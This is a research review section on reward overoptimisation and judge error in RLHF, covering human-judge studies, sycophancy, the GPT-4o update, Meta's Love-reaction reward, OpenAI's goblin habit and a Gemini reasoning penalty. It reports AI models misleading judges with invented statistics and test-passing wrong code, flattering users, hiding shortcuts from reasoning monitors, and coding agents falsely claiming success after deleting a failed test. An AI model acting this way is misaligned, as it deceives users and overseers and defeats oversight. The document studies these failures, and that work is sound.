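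Larger judges generally trained better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. With reasoning judges, larger policies also peaked sooner, with the 4-billion-parameter policy peaking around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter one around step 130. This looks more like Pan and colleagues' result than Gao and colleagues', although one set of runs is not enough evidence to decide between them. Weaker regularisation was not always harmful. In a separate test with a verdict-only judge, the weakest setting gave the highest gold rating.

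The experiment does not establish that reasoning makes a judge worse for training policies. The two groups of judges also learned by different methods, and the gold judge was itself a verdict-only model of the same family, so it may share the preferences of the judges that did well. When Raychev and colleagues had another model with 235 billion parameters compare 80 pairs of stories from the best policies, it preferred the story from verdict-only training in 42 pairs, close to the 40 expected by chance. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated policy trained with a verdict-only judge began with the same line. The gold judge could not detect this repetition because it compared only two stories at a time.

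## Experiments with human judges and checkable answers

An experiment can measure the judgement error that gold models leave out by using human judges and an answer key hidden from them. The learned score gives r̂, the judges' approval gives h, and the key gives U, or at least the part of U that concerns correctness.

### Human preference as optimisation increases

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) observed the overoptimisation curve with human judges two years before Gao and colleagues measured it with a gold model. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, they trained language models to summarise Reddit posts, optimising several policies against an early version of their reward model with KL penalties of different strengths. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with those the posters had written.

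Human preference peaked under light optimisation. With further optimisation, the labellers liked the summaries less, and their preference for them fell further below the reward model's predictions, until the model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. One overoptimised policy had a KL divergence of 250, about 25 times the highest that Gao and colleagues reached with best-of-n sampling.

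The two curves in this experiment are r̂ and h, so the gap between them is estimation error. At the same average learned score, labellers rated best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning about equally, although reinforcement learning had moved further from the base policy. Gao and colleagues later found much the same pattern with a gold model in place of human labellers, which gives some support to using gold models to study estimation error.

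Part of the estimation error concerned length. When a labeller improved a summary by shortening it, a later reward model preferred the improved version only about two-thirds of the time, while other people preferred it about three-quarters of the time.

Stiennon and colleagues gave labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback to keep judgement error small. Labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more than researchers agreed with one another (73%), so h is a good match for the researchers' opinion. Measuring agreement can't detect mistakes that both groups make, but these are probably rare when anyone can check a two-sentence summary against a short post.

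### When approval rises and correctness does not

Longer texts and programs are much harder to check. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge answers a policy gave before and after RLHF training, on two tasks with answer keys.

The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about stories of around 5,000 tokens. The policy chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The 35 judges, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the story and had three minutes to decide. Wen and colleagues trained one policy on a general reward model fitted to votes from the public comparison site Chatbot Arena. They trained another on a reward model fitted to people's verdicts on such arguments.

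The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. The judges were ten students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. There were too few human verdicts to fit a reward model, so the policy was rewarded when its program passed the problem's two simplest tests. This imitated judges in a pilot study, who wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. The judges' verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with this reward, nearly as high as the 0.63 between one judge and another, but only 0.49 with actual correctness.

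| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. Setting h = 1 for an approved answer and U = 1 for a correct one puts approval and correctness on the same scale, so the results can go directly into the accounting identity. In the programming task, Δh is 0.143 and ΔU is close to zero, so an increase in judgement error, h − U, accounts for nearly all of the rise in approval.

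The trained policies had become better at defending wrong answers. They invented statistics that judges found convincing, whereas the base policy's inventions were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test a judge wrote. In one case, such a program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the base policy's program passed 58.3% but typically failed a judge's first test.

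Wen and colleagues also trained policies on the answer keys themselves. Correctness improved, and the remaining wrong answers misled judges far less often. This suggests that the rewards, rather than the training algorithm, caused the problem.

Three minutes may be too short. Most people need about a quarter of an hour to read a story of 5,000 tokens. Even on answers produced before training, the judges were wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Wen and colleagues reply that earlier studies used similar limits and that the people whose votes train and rank chatbots often spend about a minute. They acknowledge that they did not test other time limits or judges of differing ability.

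The judges' pay is less of a concern, because a correct verdict on a story earned $3 and a wrong one $1.50, which gave them a reason to look for the truth that ordinary users lack. They also spent slightly more time on the trained policy's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. Errors increased for between 71% and 90% of judges, depending on the setting.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise the most damaging objection. They examined the training code and found that it cut off the stories so early that 86–88% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never saw the stories. In a rerun of the original setup, the policy gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

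Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, giving both models the full story. They also switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the learned reward rose. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell.

Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws were part of the design, because real judges also work with limited information. Chandna and colleagues objected that the paper never mentions these flaws, and that judges in the earlier work it drew on had other aids for checking an argument.

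The critics seem right that this was not an ordinary training run. By the covariance identity, optimisation raises correctness only if the reward favours correct answers, and a reward model that has not seen the story has little basis for telling which answers are correct. The size of the effect is therefore a poor guide to what happens in a competent pipeline. But Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and its central measurement still stands. People who had the story in front of them accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers. The programming result is also less open to criticism. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code, but most of the descriptions were complete.

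Both sides accept that the incentive exists, and they disagree mainly about how often standard training produces the behaviour it favours. Chandna and colleagues note that production systems have learned to mislead people when developers optimised for approval from users rather than from hired judges. This distinction matters for the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew.

### Agreement and truth

Judges can also prefer an answer because it agrees with the user. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this preference in 15,000 of the comparisons Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants. GPT-4 described how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, and a statistical model predicted people's choices from these descriptions. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthfulness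 also made an answer more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed that probability by more than about six percentage points.

They then tested the preference on 266 common misconceptions. A user stated each misconception, and one answer agreed persuasively while the other corrected the user. The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored agreement above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above agreement, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored agreement higher 45% of the time.

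These figures compare r̂ with U, so they combine both errors. To isolate h − U, Sharma and colleagues gave the same choice to crowd workers who had no internet access and did not necessarily hold the misconception. The workers usually preferred the explained correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Collecting more comparisons from such judges would therefore not fully correct the reward model.

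Sharma and colleagues measured three kinds of sycophancy. Best-of-n sampling with the Claude 2 reward model reduced two of them, but two increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. In another test, a model instructed to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 answers to each of the hardest misconceptions. The reward model's top-rated answer was sycophantic about 75% of the time. With a judge that always preferred the truth, the figure was about 25%, because some sets contained no truthful answer.

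In a larger study, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that agreeing with someone who is right is not a fault. They had a language model grade how far answers in three datasets agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. On a sample of 299 answers, its verdicts matched the majority verdict of human graders 92% of the time.

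The gap in the table is how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable of the two than the less agreeable.

| Dataset | Gap, all claims | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In the third dataset, annotators from five countries chose among four answers and slightly favoured those that resisted an invalid moral claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the simple explanation, that people teach models to flatter because they generally like agreement, is too broad.

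That conclusion describes the data fairly, but a weak preference can still have a large effect after optimisation. In the first dataset, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%. If a reward model learned this as a fixed bonus for the more agreeable answer, the bonus under the Bradley–Terry model would be log(35.5/24.9), or about 0.35 points. With λ = 0.1, the exact solution would then multiply that answer's odds by about 35. A reward model can avoid this if it learns to give the bonus only when the user is right, but from Chatbot Arena votes on moral claims it would learn nearly the opposite.

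Some sycophancy has causes other than human comparisons. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points, without further training. They also trained a small model with an automated judge. Inappropriate agreement was 3 points higher when the judge's instructions emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness than when the instructions played them down. An assistant's sycophancy is therefore, by itself, weak evidence that its developers' human judges were at fault.

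### Helping the judges

If judgement error comes from lack of time or knowledge, another AI system might supply what the judge is missing. In an encouraging early result, Bowman and colleagues found in 2022 that people who consulted a language model answered hard questions better than either unaided people or the model alone.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed those data and suggest that people may instead have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. This strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't, so it will stop helping as models improve.

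Recchia and colleagues had 192 people answer questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language, with help from a model that was right on three questions out of four. Talking to the model raised people's accuracy from 55% to 71%, below the 75% they would have achieved by copying its answers. Half of the participants first read arguments for both options, which made them more accurate when the model was wrong but gave no significant benefit overall. In a second study, people became more confident in a model's answers, including the wrong ones, after researching them online. The researchers caution that their null results apply to these simple forms of help and provide little evidence about more elaborate ones.

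In debate, one of the more elaborate forms, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested it with a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, arguing both sides. Across all the experiments, 507 people judged pairs of statements about unfamiliar technologies. By design, about half of the judges started with a mistaken belief about the topic.

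Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser arguing for an assigned side, accuracy stayed about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Accuracy was highest in groups whose members voted with different weights, where it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

These are real improvements, but guessing would give 50%, and a reward model trained on the individual verdicts would still learn from labels that are wrong 42% of the time. If the judges' mistakes were independent and every question were equally hard, a majority of 101 such judges would be right about 94% of the time. If the mistakes cluster on questions where the wrong side has the more persuasive argument, a larger panel would make a wrong majority verdict more likely on those questions.

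Replacing the human judges with weaker AI models gave mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, but the drop was not statistically significant. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges reached 70.1% accuracy with debate on disputed claims about COVID-19, while AI judges instructed to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%.

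Judges can also get help from a critic that points out flaws. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites evidence that AI critiques help people find mistakes in summaries and code, but also that critics invent problems.

All of these studies measure h − U for fixed answers or arguments. An assisted judge may be accurate on current answers and still fail once a policy has trained against the judge's verdicts. Carro and colleagues describe early evidence on this from AI judges. In one experiment, training debaters improved mathematical accuracy, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In another, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), debate led to less reward hacking than standard training on AI feedback.

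### Tasks with and without an answer key

The answer keys in these experiments come mostly from slow human judgement. Three to five people without a time limit determined the right answer to each QuALITY question, and people without a time limit also wrote the APPS tests. Wen and colleagues therefore compared hurried verdicts with careful ones. The same comparison is possible for any task where answers can be checked with enough work. Such tasks are an exception to the usual problem, because developers can measure judgement error on them and can often avoid it by training on the key. They still miss any error that the key doesn't cover, such as a bug that none of the 34 tests would catch.

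The advantage disappears if a judge's opinion replaces the answer key. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) trained small models on school arithmetic with other language models as judges. The strongest judge accepted an answer that gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41. Late in training, this judge accepted about half of all wrong answers, and the weaker judges accepted 76% to 99%.

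Developers might hope to measure how often judges err on checkable tasks and then correct the approval rates on other tasks. If judges accept a share t of correct answers and a share f of wrong ones, and a share c of the answers is correct, then

approval = c·t + (1 − c)·f, so c = (approval − f)/(t − f).

Suppose judges accept 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, and 30% of a policy's answers are correct. Judges then approve 45% of all answers, and the formula correctly recovers the 30%. If training leaves correctness unchanged but makes wrong answers more persuasive, so that judges accept 50% of them, approval rises to 59%. With the old error rates, the formula now gives 58% correctness, nearly double the true figure. Wen and colleagues observed increases of this size, so developers would have to keep remeasuring the error rates on the policy's answers as training continues.

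Even then, the correction assumes that judges make mistakes at the same rate on tasks without an answer key. They may well do worse, since a task often lacks a key because it is hard to check. Length alone can make judges less accurate. *OSReward* (2026) tested AI judges on recordings of agents operating a computer. On tasks of more than 16 steps, the judges' accuracy fell from 76% to 57%, and the share of failures they accepted rose from 20% to 37%. They saw only the last five screenshots, which are not enough to confirm that an agent completed a long task. Lang and colleagues analysed this problem, in which the evaluator is only partly informed.

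For some tasks, more time and better evidence would not produce an answer key. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) had experts rate AI answers about mental health. The intraclass correlation for whether an answer kept appropriate boundaries was 0.087, so differences between the answers explained only about 9% of the variation in the ratings. The experts disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. The average of their ratings might not match any expert's view.

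## Observations of models in use and in production training

ChatGPT's users can mark an answer with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Unlike hired judges, they are often rating advice about their own lives, and they can seldom check it. In April 2025, OpenAI used these ratings as an additional reward in an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become too eager to please.

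### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains its chat models against several reward signals at once, and the signals' relative weights affect how the models behave. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the April 2025 GPT-4o update as a set of changes meant, among other things, to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

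A made-up example shows how testing each change separately can miss this. Suppose the combined reward scores a flattering answer 1 point below a frank one, and each of three changes moves the gap by 0.4 points in favour of flattery. With λ = 0.1, the exact solution before any change divides the flattering answer's odds by about 22,000. With any one change, it still divides them by about 400, so flattery remains rare. With all three, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher than the frank one, and training multiplies its odds by 7.4.

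The combined model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy. The small number of users who received it in an A/B test also seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users.

OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT-4o update on Friday 25 April. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, reports complaints that the model had become fawning. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user objected to "absurd, unearned praise" and cited being called "divine and chosen". OpenAI acknowledged that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. It changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

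The A/B test could not easily have caught the problem, because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The same kind of approval was both the reward in training and the evidence that training had worked. If users rate flattery too highly, the reward and the test results both rise. Ziegler and colleagues had warned about this circularity in 2019. The expert testers, who applied a different standard, were the ones who noticed something.

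OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That may help with praise that people soon tire of, but it would not help with an assistant that gradually changes what its users find satisfying. The second account also announced that behaviour problems can now block a launch even when A/B tests look good. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before release.

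How much each change contributed is unclear. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and wrote that each change "may have played a part". Its two accounts contain no figures for how often the model flattered people before and after the update. The ratings are a plausible cause, because people favour agreement in several sets of comparison data, but nobody outside the company can check whether the ratings alone would have been enough to cause the flattery.

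### Love reactions as a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a cleaner test, which Meta ran on its own chatbot. The researchers trained a reward model to predict whether a user would give an answer a Love reaction, a heart emoji that about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive. They chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to remain active in their second week. Before using the reward model to train the chatbot, they checked it against ten earlier versions. Its average score for each version correlated at 0.95 with the change in Love reactions that Meta had seen in live tests.

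Meta then trained three versions that differed only in the weight on this reward, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. Meta assigned users to the versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts. Love reactions rose by 9.7% with a weight of 0.1 and by 28% with a weight of 0.3. If one message in a thousand normally gets a Love reaction, a 28% rise is about three more per 10,000 messages.

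The answers also became more "positive and bubbly". Helpfulness scores fell, more so with the higher weight, and safety scores fell by similar amounts in both versions. Han and colleagues nevertheless report a 28% gain "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which seems generous. The scores came from reward models, though, so they don't show how much worse the answers were for readers.

With too much optimisation, the model kept ending its answers with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!". Users often give a heart when they close a pleasant conversation, so farewells predict hearts in the training data, but adding a farewell does not improve an answer. The reward model's correlation of 0.95 did not reveal this problem, because none of the ten versions used to calculate it had been optimised directly for hearts.

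Meta changed only one weight and assigned users at random, so the reward must have caused the differences between the three versions. This is much stronger evidence than OpenAI could offer about GPT-4o.

### Fifteen versions of a chat model

Another Meta project shows how much reward training can achieve when developers take small steps and check the results often. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For each version, the team collected recent conversations, had annotators compare answers, trained new reward models and then updated the chat model.

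They relied mainly on trained annotators, because signals such as emoji reactions remained noisy even after heavy filtering. They also discarded pairs of answers that differed too much in length or number of emojis, to keep the reward model from learning to prefer longer or emoji-heavy answers. For evaluation, they added a second reward model that compares two answers directly and was not used in reinforcement learning.

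Meta released eight of the versions to the public and tested each for seven days against a baseline. Seven increased engagement, by up to 8.8% on a measure of breadth and 19.4% on a measure of depth. The model's instruction-following rate rose from 59.2% to 84.8%, and violations fell from 26.6% to 5.8%.

The second pair of figures is the better evidence of benefit, because a user who writes instructions for a character presumably wants the model to follow them, while people can spend more time with a chatbot without being better off. Neither result isolates the effect of the learned reward, since each version also involved new data and further training on example answers. The gains are still hard to dismiss. They fit the theorem that a little optimisation helps when the learned and true rewards are correlated, and the finding that Ouyang and colleagues' labellers preferred a small trained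 model to GPT-3.

Version 12 won more than 70% of comparisons according to the user reward model, but real engagement fell. Nie and colleagues detected the gap because they measured engagement directly after each release. A developer who wanted to know whether users were better off would have had no such direct measure.

According to OpenAI, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update. People use it for many reasons, so this figure doesn't isolate the effect of reward training. But so many people probably wouldn't keep returning to an assistant that training had made useless to them.

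### Tracing a verbal habit to its reward

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. The habit was mostly harmless, which may be why OpenAI published such a detailed investigation. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward for the "Nerdy" personality, one of several styles users could choose.

Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The first clue to the cause came later, with GPT-5.4. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, which made mentions per response about 78 times as frequent with Nerdy as without it. This difference alone did not show that the reward was the cause, because Nerdy's instructions asked for playful language and might have produced the goblins by themselves.

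OpenAI compared outputs for the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the Nerdy reward tended to score the outputs with these words higher. The covariance formula ΔU = Cov_π0(U, w) explains why this is good evidence that the reward made the words more common. U can be any quantity, including one that is 1 when an answer mentions a goblin and 0 otherwise. Mentions of goblins become more common if training favours the answers that contain them, even if the reward was responding to something else in those answers, such as a joke.

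OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy instructions, but mentions of the creatures increased by nearly the same proportion without those instructions as with them. The company also reused model outputs as training examples, and it found many mentions of goblins in the training data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality.

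OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool to limit mentions of goblins. Once OpenAI suspected the word, it could count how often it appeared. A slight tendency to sound too certain could spread in the same way, but searching for a word would not detect it.

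### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check whether a model took a shortcut, such as exploiting a flaw in a test instead of solving the problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to this reasoning as well. The case concerns proxies in general more than rewards fitted to human comparisons.

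A model can avoid such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them. Mentions of shortcuts fell by 61% over the run, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The 61% refers to how often words related to such shortcuts appeared, so someone who counted only those words would have seen a great improvement. Meanwhile, features of the model's solutions that are associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. If shortcuts themselves also increased by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Mentioned shortcuts would have fallen only from 89 to 80, while unmentioned ones would have risen from 11 to 46.

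After Google hid the reasoning from the penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run. This supports Google's view that the penalty had suppressed them in the affected run. However, the comparison involves only one run of each kind, and the affected run was small and not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may differ in a full-scale model. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

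### How often it happens, and why

All of these reports come from developers who noticed a problem, investigated it and decided to publish. Users complained about flattery, and employees joked about goblins. An error that pleased users and embarrassed no one would be less likely to lead to an investigation, so the number of published cases would be a poor estimate of how common such errors are.

Outsiders can directly measure how often some behaviours occur. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study for the research organisation Transluce, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of the sessions, and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2%. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then announced that the tests were converted. The sessions came from a public dataset and from Transluce's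 own work, so the rates may differ elsewhere.

A rate of 2% does not show what caused the behaviour. A reward model may have preferred confident summaries, the agent may have learned the habit from human-written text, or an automated check may have passed whether or not the deleted test was there. Collecting more sessions would make the rate more precise but would not help distinguish between these explanations.

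Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition for measuring which pressures during reinforcement learning make a given trait more common. The researchers have checked it on several models and training procedures. A method of this kind might determine how much of the flattery in the GPT-4o update came from the ratings, but it would need OpenAI's records from the training runs, which users do not have.
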